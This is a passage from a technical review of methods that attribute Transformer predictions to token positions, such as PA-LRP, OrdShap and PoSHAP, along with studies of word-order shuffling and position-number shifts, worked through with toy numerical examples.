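They describe two possible errors. One is the hidden bias of the softmax, which may lead LRP to credit tokens even when equal attention scores contain no evidence for any of them. The other comes from using the gradient at one point to estimate the effect of a large change. Suppose two tokens both have an attention score of 5 and their values are 2 and −1. Each has a weight of 0.5, so the output is 0.5. The gradient for the first score is 0.75, so the straight-line estimate for setting that score to zero is a fall of 5 × 0.75 = 3.75. The output falls by only 1.48, because the first token's weight can't drop below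 zero.

To locate the problem, You and colleagues switched from AttnLRP's treatment to CP-LRP's in some layers only. On SST, switching layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than switching all twelve layers did. Switching layers 1 to 6 raised it to only 0.29. They conclude that the middle and later layers contribute most of the error.

The IMDB results fit that conclusion less well. Switching the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while switching the first seven raised it to 0.30. Yet another mixture did best in the masking tests, where switching every layer except the first gave the largest gap on SST, 0.98. Passing some relevance through the softmax therefore seems useful, but the best layers for it depend on the data and the test.

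This result is awkward for PA-LRP's rotary rule because all of a rotation's relevance passes through a softmax, whereas a token can also receive relevance through the values and the skip connections. If the softmax step distorts relevance, it distorts the positional part of the heatmap more than the token part. Switching to CP-LRP would not help because it assigns no relevance to rotations.

The additive rule does not have this problem. Bakish and colleagues point out that their input-level rules work with any LRP method, so one could run CP-LRP on BERT and then divide each input vector's relevance between word and position. They tested the additive rule only with AttnLRP and only on images.

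### From BERT to rotary models

BERT and LLaMA use the same softmax formula, so the two errors that You and colleagues describe can also occur in LLaMA, even though it has different positional encodings and, unlike BERT, a causal mask. The size of the errors depends on how large and how similar the attention scores are, which may differ between models and between layers. You and colleagues limit their findings to BERT, to a small attention network without a softmax, and to an example with three numbers.

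Other evidence suggests that the ranking of the methods could reverse. In the verb test described earlier, AttnLRP did better than CP-LRP on Llama-3.2-1B, which uses RoPE. It also did better on BERT, the model family on which You and colleagues found it worse, so the ranking depends on the test as well as the model. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on LLaMA 2, Mixtral, Flan-T5 and image Transformers, though they were evaluating their own method.

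The BERT result is therefore a good reason to repeat the leave-one-out comparison on a rotary model, with PA-LRP included, rather than to dismiss the rotary rule in advance. Even that comparison would concern only tokens, because leave-one-out, like masking, removes a word and leaves every position number unchanged. An equivalent test for position would keep the word and change its position.

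## Tests that move a token to other positions

*OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) proposes an attribution method that moves tokens around and measures each one's contribution at every position in the sequence. The method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works whether the model encodes position with learned vectors, rotations or distance biases.

### The Shapley value

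OrdShap builds on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. For attribution, the tokens are the members, and v(S) is the model's output when only the tokens in the set S are visible and the rest are masked. Imagine revealing the tokens one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the change in output when it appears. The Shapley value of token i is its average credit over all such orders, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* writes as

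φ_i = (1/d!) Σ_π [ v(Pre_i ∪ {i}) − v(Pre_i) ]

Here d is the number of tokens, π is an order of revealing them, and Pre_i is the set of tokens that come before i in that order.

Suppose a bag and a hat are worth 3 together and nothing separately. The hat adds 3 if it comes after the bag and nothing if it comes first, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5, and so is the bag's.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies the four conditions listed in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026). The scores add up to the total (efficiency), the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the separate scores (linearity), a member who never changes the payoff gets zero (null player), and interchangeable members get equal scores (symmetry).

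The order in these definitions determines only which tokens are still masked when a new one appears. Every token still appears in its usual place in the text. An exact calculation for a text of d tokens needs the output for all 2^d sets of tokens, which is about a million when d is 20.

### A score for every token at every position

OrdShap repeats the Shapley calculation on reordered copies of the input. Let φ_i(σ) be the Shapley value of token i after the whole sequence has been put into the order σ. The score of token i at position ℓ is the average of φ_i(σ) over all orders that place i at ℓ:

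γ_iℓ = average of φ_i(σ) over all σ with token i at position ℓ

For d tokens this gives a table of d × d scores, with one row per token and one column per position. Hill and colleagues summarize each row with two numbers. The value score, which they call OrdShap-VI, is the row's average:

γ̄_i = (1/d) Σ_ℓ γ_iℓ

The position score, OrdShap-PI, is the slope of the straight line that fits the row best:

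β_i = Σ_ℓ (ℓ − ℓ̄)(γ_iℓ − γ̄_i) / Σ_ℓ (ℓ − ℓ̄)²

where ℓ̄ is the middle position. A positive slope means that the token raises the output more when it stands later.

Hill and colleagues illustrate this with six items drawn from a pile in the order hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after the bag and nothing otherwise, so the three hats are worth nothing. A pair of gloves after the bag is worth 2, but a pair needs a left glove, so the two right gloves are also worth nothing. The sequence is therefore worth 0. Masking items doesn't change that value, so every ordinary Shapley value is 0.

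The OrdShap scores follow from the example with one bag and one hat. Whenever a hat comes after the bag, the two share the hat's 3 equally. If a hat is at position ℓ and the other items are in random order, the bag comes before it with probability (ℓ − 1)/5, so the hat's score is 1.5 × (ℓ − 1)/5 = 0.3(ℓ − 1). If the bag is at position ℓ, each of the three hats comes after it with probability (6 − ℓ)/5, so the bag's score is 3 × 1.5 × (6 − ℓ)/5 = 0.9(6 − ℓ).

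| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Value score | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hat | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| Bag | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | −0.9 |
| Each glove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The value scores add up to 3 × 0.75 + 2.25 = 4.5. This is the average worth of the six items over all orders, because each hat comes after the bag half the time.

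In their discussion of the example, Hill and colleagues write that the hat has a strongly negative position score and loses value in later positions, but they probably meant the bag. By their definition the hat's slope is positive, and a few sentences earlier they say that hats gain value in later positions.

In the table, the three hats score 0, 0.3 and 0.6 at their actual positions, and the bag scores 1.8. These scores add up to 2.7, although the actual sequence is worth 0, because OrdShap holds only one item in place at a time and shuffles the others. Subtracting an item's value score from its score at its actual position would show whether that position is better or worse than average for the item. The bag gets 1.8 − 2.25 = −0.45, and the hats get −0.75, −0.45 and −0.15. Hill and colleagues don't propose this calculation, but it comes closer than the slope to measuring the effect of an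 item's actual position.

### The link to game theory

The value score has a counterpart in game theory. Sanchez and Bergantiños (1997), in *On values for generalized characteristic functions*, extended the Shapley value to games in which the payoff depends on the order of the members as well as on who they are. Michalak, Szczepański and colleagues (2014), in *Implementation and Computation of a Value for Generalized Characteristic Function Games*, explain it with three players. Player 1 can take any place in the order when joining players 2 and 3, so the Sanchez-Bergantiños value subtracts the average payoff over the two orders of players 2 and 3 from the average over all six orders of the three players.

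An earlier extension by Nowak and Radzik lets the newcomer join only at the end. In the hat example, it would give each hat 1.5 and the bag nothing, because a bag that joins last has no hats after it. Both extensions divide the same total of 4.5. The Sanchez-Bergantiños version suits text better, since a word's effect can depend on the words that follow it.

A game of this kind depends only on the relative order of the members present. OrdShap's reordered inputs also include the distances between visible tokens, because every masked token leaves a placeholder. Hill and colleagues remove this dependence on distance by averaging the output over all arrangements that keep the visible tokens in the same relative order. They prove that the value scores are the Sanchez-Bergantiños values of the averaged game and therefore the only scores that satisfy versions of the four Shapley conditions adapted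 to ordered groups.

The averaging is unnecessary only if moving the placeholders has no effect on the output. That assumption is doubtful for a Transformer, where a gap changes the distance between the tokens on either side of it. The proof also covers only the value scores, and no comparable conditions uniquely identify the slope as the right measure of position.

### Two approximations and their cost

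A sequence of d tokens has d! orders and 2^d sets of visible tokens, so an exact calculation takes 46,080 model runs for six tokens and 3.7 billion for ten. Hill and colleagues offer two approximations. The sampling algorithm estimates the whole table. For each token, it draws L random orders of the sequence, combines each with K random sets of visible tokens, and runs the model with and without the token, which takes about 2dKL runs in total. The least-squares algorithm estimates only the value and position scores. It fits the scores for all tokens at once, using the model's outputs on about KL masked and reordered inputs.

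Anyone implementing the paper's algorithms should check two formulas. The sampling pseudocode divides every total by KL, although only about one in d of the sampled orders puts the token at any given position. This makes the entries d times too small, so the bag's score at position 1 would be 0.75 instead of 4.5. The least-squares algorithm requires the value scores to add up to the average output plus the output for a fully masked input, but it should subtract the second output, as the proof in the appendix does. If these outputs were 0.8 and 0.5, the scores should add up to 0.3 instead of 1.3.

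The least-squares slopes also differ slightly from the table's slopes. Solving the least-squares problem exactly for the hat example gives +0.303 and −0.909 instead of +0.3 and −0.9. Hill and colleagues give no bound on this difference for other models.

On a task with hospital records from the eICU database, the sampling algorithm took 41 minutes per patient and the least-squares algorithm took 29 seconds. KernelSHAP, a standard method for estimating ordinary Shapley values, took 0.7 seconds, and integrated gradients took 0.13 seconds. Hill and colleagues used the least-squares algorithm for most of their experiments to save computation.

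### Results on hospital records and film reviews

Two of the datasets come from intensive care units: MIMIC-III, with over 60,000 stays at one Boston hospital, and eICU, with over 200,000 stays across the United States. Each input lists up to 150 tests, drugs and infusions from a patient's first 12 hours, in order. Hill and colleagues removed numbers such as doses, so the inputs show which drug a patient received but not how much. For each of these datasets, they trained small three-layer BERT models to predict whether the patient would die and whether the stay would last at least three days. They also used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to classify IMDB reviews, and treated each sentence as one unit.

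They compared OrdShap with KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and three other attribution methods (LIME, DeepLIFT and LOCO, a form of leave-one-out) on 200 test inputs per model. To test the position scores, they took the tokens with the largest scores and moved those with positive scores to the end and those with negative scores to the beginning. If the scores are right, the probability of the predicted class should rise. The table shows the area under the probability curve as more tokens move, and higher is better:

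| Task | Best of the five other methods | Random scores | OrdShap position scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, long stay | 0.783 | 0.761 | 0.885 |
| eICU, mortality | 0.792 | 0.781 | 0.963 |
| MIMIC-III, long stay | 0.764 | 0.752 | 0.809 |
| MIMIC-III, mortality | 0.783 | 0.783 | 0.808 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.874 | 0.870 | 0.883 |

The gains on eICU are many times the standard errors, which are 0.005 and 0.007 for OrdShap and at most 0.023 for the other methods. They show that OrdShap can find moves that change these models' predictions. They are weaker evidence that it beats the other methods, which were not designed to indicate a direction of movement. A positive KernelSHAP score means that a token supports the prediction at its current position, which does not imply that it would support it more at the end. The random scores lie between 0 and 1, so they always move tokens to the end. A harder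 comparison would move each token to both ends, one token at a time, and use the measured changes as scores.

On IMDB, the gain of 0.009 is about one standard error, and the output stayed nearly flat as sentences moved. Hill and colleagues conclude that the model can judge sentiment regardless of sentence order. (Experiments that shuffle whole sentences test this more directly.)

The tests of the value scores kept or masked the highest-scoring tokens, shuffled the result, and measured how often the model still made its original prediction. OrdShap did best in all five tests that kept tokens and in four of the five that masked them. KernelSHAP did best in the masking test on IMDB. Most of the margins are small. On MIMIC-III long stays, OrdShap scored 0.899 against 0.898 for KernelSHAP, with standard errors of 0.011. The largest margin was in the masking test on eICU long stays, where lower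 is better and OrdShap scored 0.573 against 0.614 for DeepLIFT, with standard errors of 0.028 and 0.025. The shuffling step also favours scores that average over shuffled inputs, as OrdShap's do.

A case study of one patient, for whom the model predicted a short stay, is harder to interpret. KernelSHAP gave a bedside glucose test a high score, while OrdShap attributed the test's importance mainly to its position, with a later position shifting the prediction toward a longer stay. Hill and colleagues say the KernelSHAP score was high because the test came late in the sequence. But its late position should then have reduced its support for a short stay, unless the score they call high was large and negative.

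### A synthetic model with known answers

Hospital records have no known correct attributions, so Hill and colleagues also built a model in which the role of each token is known. It reads ten tokens and adds up their values. At position i, token A is worth 0.1i² + 2, B is worth 0.1i², C is worth 2 and D is worth 0. Three more tokens have the negated values of A, B and C. OrdShap's two scores separated all seven kinds of token, both for the plain sum and after a sigmoid function mapped the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The other methods, which give one number per token, could not separate them.

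If a masked token counts as zero, B's expected scores for the plain sum are 3.85 for value, the average of 0.1i² over ten positions, and 1.1 for position. A's are 5.85 and 1.1, and C's are 2 and 0. B has a higher value score than C even though B's worth depends entirely on its position. A high value score therefore means that a token contributes a lot at an average position, not that its contribution is independent of position.

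This model is also the easiest possible case for the method, because a token's worth depends on its position but not on its neighbours.

### Averages over a dataset

An earlier method avoids reordering. Dickinson and Meyer (2022), in *Positional SHAP (PoSHAP) for Interpretation of machine learning models*, studied recurrent networks that predict properties of peptides (short chains of amino acids, here 8 to 10 long), such as how strongly a peptide binds to a protein of the immune system. They ran KernelSHAP on each peptide in a test set, then averaged the scores of each amino acid at each position. The resulting table gives, for example, the average contribution of glycine at position 2.

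PoSHAP explains only real peptides and never moves an amino acid to another position. Its scores rest partly on artificial sequences, though, because KernelSHAP fills hidden positions with values from a background set of 100 samples that summarize the training data. Peptides with glycine at position 2 may also differ in other ways from those with glycine at position 7, and the averages mix these differences with the effect of position. Dickinson and Meyer examine part of this problem, for instance by comparing the scores of glycine at position 2 when lysine follows and when it doesn't. The method also needs many examples of every token at every position, which is feasible with 20 amino acids and 10 positions but much harder with a language model's vocabulary. PoSHAP describes a dataset, whereas OrdShap explains a single input.

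*Position-SHAP*, a measure for image models from *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025), summarizes position even further. It treats the positional encoding itself as a member of the group and uses shuffled position vectors as its reference. The measure is the encoding's share of the combined Shapley value of encoding and image, averaged over the images the model classifies correctly. Exchanging two position vectors has the same effect as exchanging the two patches in an image Transformer that adds position vectors to patches, so shuffling the vectors is another way of moving tokens.

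### What else changes when a token moves

Many reordered inputs are unlike anything the model saw in training. The words of "The dog bit the man" have 60 different orders, and few of them are English sentences. Reordering a hospital record can put a treatment before the test that prompted it. In an example from Hill and colleagues, the model predicts a short stay for a patient but a long one for many reorderings of the same events. The model may have learned that timing matters, or it may respond erratically to orders that never occur, and OrdShap's scores don't distinguish between these explanations. Masking adds to the problem because it also hides about half the tokens on average.

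The method can be adapted to some constraints. Hill and colleagues describe a version for records with several hospital visits, which averages over orderings within a visit and uses the real times between visits. This version doesn't exclude impossible sequences of events across visits. The only limitation they discuss in their conclusion is the amount of computation required.

A slope also describes only steady changes. The straight line for token B in the synthetic model gives −1.1 at position 1, where B's worth is actually +0.1. If a token scored 4 at the first and last of six positions and 0 in between, its slope would be zero. The full table would show this pattern, but the faster algorithm doesn't compute that table.

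Effects that depend on neighbours are even easier to miss. Suppose a text has six tokens and the output is 1 if "not" stands directly before "good" and 0 otherwise. In a text that contains "not good", the ordinary Shapley value of each word is 0.5. Under OrdShap, "not" scores 0.1 at each of the first five positions, because "good" follows it in only one in five orderings of the other tokens, and 0 at the last. Its value score is therefore 0.08, and its position score, the slope, is −0.014. Word order decides the output, yet the position score is close to zero, and it would be even closer in a longer text. Missing these effects matters for models with RoPE or ALiBi, whose encodings represent distances between tokens.

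Finally, no token can move without displacing others. If the first hat in the example moves to position 4, the result depends on how the other items move. If the items in between shift forward, the order becomes hat, hat, bag, hat, glove, glove, which is worth 3. If the hat and the bag swap places, all three hats come after the bag and the sequence is worth 9. OrdShap's slope predicts a gain of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 because it averages over random arrangements of the other items. It should not be read as a forecast for one particular edit of the actual text.

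### Moving a token and dividing an output

PA-LRP divides the output for the actual sequence among the tokens and their positions, while OrdShap measures how the output would change if the tokens were in other positions. Their results can disagree even when both calculations are correct.

A toy model reads two tokens and adds up all the numbers it receives. The token embeddings are 2 and 5 and the position vectors are 1 and 3, so the output is (2 + 1) + (5 + 3) = 11. A masked token has an embedding of 0.

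| | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-LRP, credit to the token | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| PA-LRP, credit to position | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| OrdShap value score | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| OrdShap position score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PA-LRP attributes 4 of the output's 11 to position, which matches the 4 that the position vectors added. OrdShap gives both tokens a position score of zero, and exchanging the tokens does leave the output at 11. OrdShap counts the 4 as part of the output for a fully masked input, which still contains both position vectors.

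In the hat example, the methods disagree in the opposite direction. The actual sequence is worth 0, so the scores from any method that conserves relevance must add up to zero. If the network computed that 0 without large cancelling terms, such a method would have almost no relevance to distribute. OrdShap still gives large position scores, because moving the bag to the front would raise the sequence's worth from 0 to 9.

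A token's positional relevance therefore doesn't establish whether moving the token would change the prediction. Moving tokens gives more direct evidence of whether word order mattered, but it can't confirm or refute the share of an output that PA-LRP assigns to position, because it measures a different quantity.

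## Tests that shuffle words or shift position numbers

A positional attribution should be large only where position affects the prediction. Researchers can find these cases by changing the word order and running the model again. Studies from 2020 to 2022 found that language models of the time often gave the same answer after their input was shuffled, so many popular tasks are poor tests of positional attribution. Sentence pairs such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are better tests because they differ only in word order. Another experiment keeps the word order and adds the same amount to every position number. This shift can change the answer of a model with learned position encodings, but in exact arithmetic it cannot change that of a rotary model.

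### Shuffling the input of a trained model

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 shuffled versions of each pair, with every word moved from its original place. RoBERTa, a Transformer with learned position vectors, labelled 90.6% of the original pairs correctly. For 98.7% of the pairs, it gave the correct label to at least one shuffled version.

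The 98.7% is less striking than it sounds, because a model guessing at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. A more useful figure is that when RoBERTa labelled the original correctly, it also labelled an average of 70.7% of the shuffled versions correctly. A model that ignored word order would score 100% on this measure, and random guessing would give about 33%. So order did affect RoBERTa's answers, but for originals it labelled correctly, it still labelled most shuffled versions correctly.

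Sinha and colleagues also asked two experts to label 200 shuffled pairs, chosen only from those RoBERTa had labelled correctly. The experts were right on 58% and 38% of them. Because the pairs were chosen this way, the comparison can't show that RoBERTa handles shuffled text better than people do.

The insensitivity was also easy to reduce. When Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to give uncertain predictions for shuffled sentences, the share of pairs with at least one correctly labelled shuffled version fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on normal sentences. The network could detect that the order was wrong, but its ordinary training had rarely required it to use that information.

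Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, ran a similar test on six yes-or-no tasks from GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. They used classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and kept only examples that a classifier had got right, with equal numbers of both answers. Accuracy therefore starts at 100%, and 50% is chance. They then shuffled all the words of one sentence in each example or, in a separate test, swapped two of its nouns:

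| Task | Accuracy after shuffling | Accuracy after swapping two nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence acceptable English? (CoLA) | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| Does one text imply the other? (RTE) | 75.7 | 85.9 |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 83.9 | 96.5 |
| Is the film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0 | 97.8 |
| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4 | 94.3 |

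The 50.7% for acceptability suggests sensitivity to word order, because the classifiers called nearly every shuffled sentence unacceptable, which matched the original label half the time. On the other tasks, most answers stayed the same. Keeping the same answer was sometimes a mistake, since swapping two nouns can make a sensible question ask how "smoking cancer" gives you "lung marijuana". But for film reviews it is often correct, because "thrilling" is praise almost anywhere in a sentence. Among reviews whose label stayed the same through five shuffles, Pham and colleagues looked up the most important word in a dictionary of positive and negative words. When the dictionary listed the word as positive, the review was always positive, and when it listed the word as negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time.

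On the question-and-passage task, RoBERTa relied on matching words. Pham and colleagues found that 15 of its 144 attention heads paired similar words in the question and the passage regardless of their positions. Switching off these heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0%. In a rotary model with such heads, PA-LRP's half split would still assign relevance to position.

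All of these classifiers date from 2018 to 2020 and are small by today's standards. From these results we can see why a task can be a poor test of positional attribution, but not how often a current large model would keep its answer after a shuffle.

### Training on shuffled text

Shuffling a trained model's input doesn't show what the model learned from word order during training. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) investigated this by training RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia articles with the words shuffled within every sentence. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary sentences for each task. On the tasks scored by accuracy, it did only 3.3 percentage points worse on average than a model trained on normal text.

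A model pre-trained on normal text without position vectors did much worse than one pre-trained on shuffled text with them. On PAWS, a paraphrase test designed to require word order, the model without position vectors scored 57.2%, about the same as a network with no pre-training, while the model trained on shuffled text scored 89.7%. It seems odd that position vectors are so valuable to a model that had never seen normal word order before fine-tuning.

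Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, found that part of the explanation was that the earlier study had shuffled words before RoBERTa's tokenizer split many of them into pieces. The pieces of each word therefore stayed together in the right order, so the model could still learn that neighbouring positions are related. In short sentences, some pairs of adjacent words also survived the shuffle by chance.

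Some information remained even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the pieces themselves. Certain words are more common in short sentences than in long ones, so knowing a word helps predict where the sentence ends. When they removed this link by drawing words at random from the whole corpus, the patterns in the position vectors disappeared.

They also trained a simple classifier to predict, from the internal vectors of two words, which came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, it was right 80.4% of the time for the normally trained model, 71.8% for the model trained on shuffled text and 50.2% for the model without position vectors.

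The small average loss also hides large differences between tasks. In the table below, the verb test and the first two tasks come from the original study, and the last two rows come from the tests that Ravishankar and colleagues ran on the same models:

| Test | Normal text | Shuffled text | No position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 |
| Implication (RTE) | 73.6 | 68.5 | 54.8 |
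| Singular or plural verb | 91.2 | 59.0 | – |
| Reading comprehension (ReCoRD) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| Whom a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |

The verb test uses the model without fine-tuning, so the model had no chance to learn normal word order afterwards, and its accuracy fell close to the 50% expected by chance. The pronoun test remains difficult even after fine-tuning. In one example of this kind of problem, Sid explains his theory to Mark but "he" fails to convince "him". To know that "he" is Sid, a reader has to know who explained the theory, which only the order of the names shows.

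These experiments also show that models can use position for more than word order. Position vectors can help a model put the pieces of a word together, and shuffling whole words doesn't disrupt this. So even if the answer stays the same after shuffling, it may still be correct to attribute part of the answer on the original sentence to position.

### Sentences that only word order can settle

Readers can usually guess what a sentence means from its words alone. Given "chef", "onion" and "chopped", they don't need the order to guess who chopped what. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) therefore studied exceptions, such as "The onion chopped the chef", in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*.

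Papadimitriou and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, on each layer of BERT and GPT-2. Each probe used a noun's internal vector to classify the noun as the subject or object of its verb. The training set contained 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary sentences. The researchers then tested the probes on sentences in which they had swapped the subject and the object, so the original and swapped versions contained the same words.

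In the early layers, the probes mostly classified words by their usual role, so they tended to label "chef" as a subject wherever it stood. In the higher layers, they classified both the original and the swapped sentences with high accuracy. An average over ordinary sentences would have hidden this change, because the words alone are usually enough to identify their roles in such sentences.

One possible explanation was that the models recorded only roughly whether a word came early or late. To test this, the researchers scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places. Probes trained and tested on these sentences did little better than chance on nouns in unusual roles, so the models' vectors contained more than a rough location. But a probe can't show that a model uses this information to make a prediction. That requires comparing the model's outputs on the original and scrambled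 sentences.

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same tokens and occupy the same five positions, with only the two nouns swapped. If every word and every position had a fixed score, the scores would add up to the same total in both sentences, so they could not explain why a model gives different answers.

### Three ways to score the dog and the man

Suppose a toy model has to decide whether the biter was a dog. It represents "dog" by 1 and "man" by −1, and the place before "bit" by 1 and the place after it by −1. It multiplies each noun's two numbers and adds the products. The output for "The dog bit the man" is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, which means yes. The output for "The man bit the dog" is −2, which means no.

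| | The dog bit the man | The man bit the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | −2 |
| Token-only map | dog 1, man 1 | dog −1, man −1 |
| Half split, credit to the token | dog 0.5, man 0.5 | dog −0.5, man −0.5 |
| Half split, credit to position | dog 0.5, man 0.5 | dog −0.5, man −0.5 |
| Score for a word and its relation to "bit" | dog before 1, man after 1 | dog after −1, man before −1 |

As in the earlier example of two tokens with different values, a reader has to compare the two token-only maps to see that order mattered. The half split, PA-LRP's rule for products, adds a positional map, but that map repeats the token map.

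Deleting negative scores makes the comparison even harder because it would leave the second sentence with an empty map. If we explained the answer "no" for that sentence instead, all its scores would become positive, and its map would be identical to the first sentence's map for "yes".

Using a reference doesn't settle how to divide the output between word and position either. If we compare each noun's place with the average of the two places, which is zero, we attribute the whole 2 to position. Comparing each noun with the average of the two nouns instead attributes it all to the words. Both calculations are correct, because the output depends entirely on the combination of word and place, which only the bottom row of the table keeps together.

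In a rotary Transformer, the closest equivalent is the attention score between two tokens. In a plane that turns by 0.5 radians per position, for example, the contents of "bit" and "dog" might contribute 2 sin(0.5Δ) to their score, where Δ is the position of "bit" minus the position of "dog". In "The dog bit the man", Δ is 3 − 2 = 1 and the contribution is 0.96. In "The man bit the dog", Δ is 3 − 5 = −2 and the contribution is −1.68. The contents are the same in both sentences, so the difference of 2.64 comes from position alone.

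This calculation assumes that "bit" can attend to later words, as it can in BERT. In a model with a causal mask, "bit" can attend to the first noun but not the second, so a later token has to combine information from the verb and the second noun. A pair score is computed before the softmax, so a complete test needs the model's output as well.

### Adding the same number to every position

If someone moves a whole sentence from positions 1–5 to positions 101–105, the order of its words and the distances between them stay the same. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*, tested whether models with learned encodings treat the two versions alike. They added no text in front of the sentence and changed only the position numbers. With a shift of k, the input for token i becomes

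x_i = E_i + P_(i+k)

One test gave four models pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and checked whether each model assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. BART, GPT-2 and OPT did much worse when the position numbers were shifted, but RoBERTa did not. GPT-2 gave more than 70% of the sentences their highest probability when there was no shift.

The researchers also tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on six other tasks. Accuracy fell on most of them, especially when the prompt contained no worked examples. But the effect was erratic, since many prompts did best at a shifted starting position. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

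Sinha and colleagues left a special start token at position 1 while moving the sentence, because shifting everything together had hurt the models even more. This changed the distance between the start token and the sentence. The change can't be the main cause of the damage, since the models did better with it than without it. But it would matter if someone repeated the procedure on a rotary model, where the distance to the start token can affect attention.

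With RoPE or ALiBi, shifting every position number by the same amount doesn't change the distances between tokens, so the attention scores stay the same. Every layer computes the same vectors, and the output is identical apart from small rounding errors. Sinha and colleagues therefore say that their test doesn't apply to models with relative encodings.

It can still test an attribution method. If a shift can't change a rotary model's output, it shouldn't change the positional attribution either. PA-LRP fails this test even in the simple case of a query and a key that are both (1, 0), in the same plane of 0.5 radians per position. Let the attention score receive a relevance equal to its own value:

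| Positions of query and key | Attention score | Relevance of both rotations | After deleting negative entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 105 and 103 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The two rotations receive a total of 0.27 both before and after the shift, but the entries that add up to it depend on the absolute angles. At positions 5 and 3, each rotation has entries of −0.014 and 0.149. At 105 and 103, the entries are −0.051 and 0.186. Deleting the negative entries leaves a larger total after the shift, even though the model's computation is unchanged. In a real model, the changes in different planes might partly cancel. Adding up the entries before removing negative numbers would avoid the problem in this example.

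PA-LRP's rule for ALiBi fails by a much wider margin, as the earlier example with the same positions showed. But with learned position vectors, a changed attribution can be correct because the model's computation changes too.

### Where evidence stands in a long prompt

A rotary model's answer can change when position numbers change unevenly. This matters in long prompts, where models often use information in the middle less than information at the beginning and end. Zhang and colleagues try to reduce this problem by changing the distances that the rotations encode, without deleting or reordering any text.

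The method runs the model twice. The first run ranks the sentences by how strongly the question's tokens attend to them in a few selected heads. In the second run, each token in a low-ranked sentence counts as less than one position in the planes that rotate quickly. This brings the evidence closer to the question in those planes, while the slow planes keep the original layout. For example, suppose 1,000 positions separate the evidence from the question, and 900 of them belong to irrelevant text. If each irrelevant token counted as a tenth of a position, the distance in the fast planes would shrink to 190.

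Zhang and colleagues tested this on NoLiMa, where a model has to find a fact that shares few words with the question, and on questions that require combining several facts. The numbers are percentages of correct answers, averaged over prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens for NoLiMa and 4,000 to 64,000 for the other task:

| Model | NoLiMa, normal positions | NoLiMa, changed positions | Combining facts, normal positions | Combining facts, changed positions |
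|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 | 46.1 | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.1 | 25.1 | 56.6 | 56.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 11.5 | 24.1 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 18.6 | 35.6 | 62.7 | 63.1 |

Position numbers clearly affect how well these models find a fact, since the text is the same in both conditions. They have little effect on how well the models combine facts. The averages don't separate prompts by where the evidence appears, so they don't measure how much accuracy the models lose when it is in the middle.

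The gain on NoLiMa may not come only from shorter distances. Squeezing irrelevant tokens together also blurs their local order, which could make them less distracting. The method also uses annotated evidence to choose its attention heads, and its settings differ between models and datasets. Still, STRING, a method that changes positions without using the question, also raised NoLiMa scores on all four models, for instance from 28.5% to 33.1% on Qwen2.5-7B.

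Attribution methods that divide up the output a model actually produced can miss the effect of position in long prompts. If a model fails to use a fact because it is too far from the question, that fact receives little attention and therefore little relevance, so a positional map would be nearly blank where position did the most harm. Moving the fact closer to the question and running the model again would reveal the effect.

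### Comparing positional scores with known effects of order

No published study appears to compare positional attributions with known effects of word order in a language model. The closest is an experiment by Pham and colleagues with LIME, which estimates each word's importance from the model's outputs on randomly masked versions of the text. In tests on RoBERTa with 100 examples per task, shuffling the words reduced the average size of their scores by 0.036 for grammatical acceptability and 0.019 for RTE, the two tasks most sensitive to word order, but by about 0.008 for the other four.

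This matches the effect of shuffling on accuracy, but it is a weak test. Pham and colleagues used only examples whose labels stayed the same through five shuffles, so they excluded the cases where order mattered most. The average size of the scores can also stay the same while credit moves from one word to another. LIME also gives each word a single score, with no separate score for its position.

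Bakish and colleagues show PA-LRP's language heatmaps on IMDB film reviews, without any controlled change in word order. The sentiment results above suggest that film reviews are a poor test of attribution to position, because a few strong words often decide the answer.

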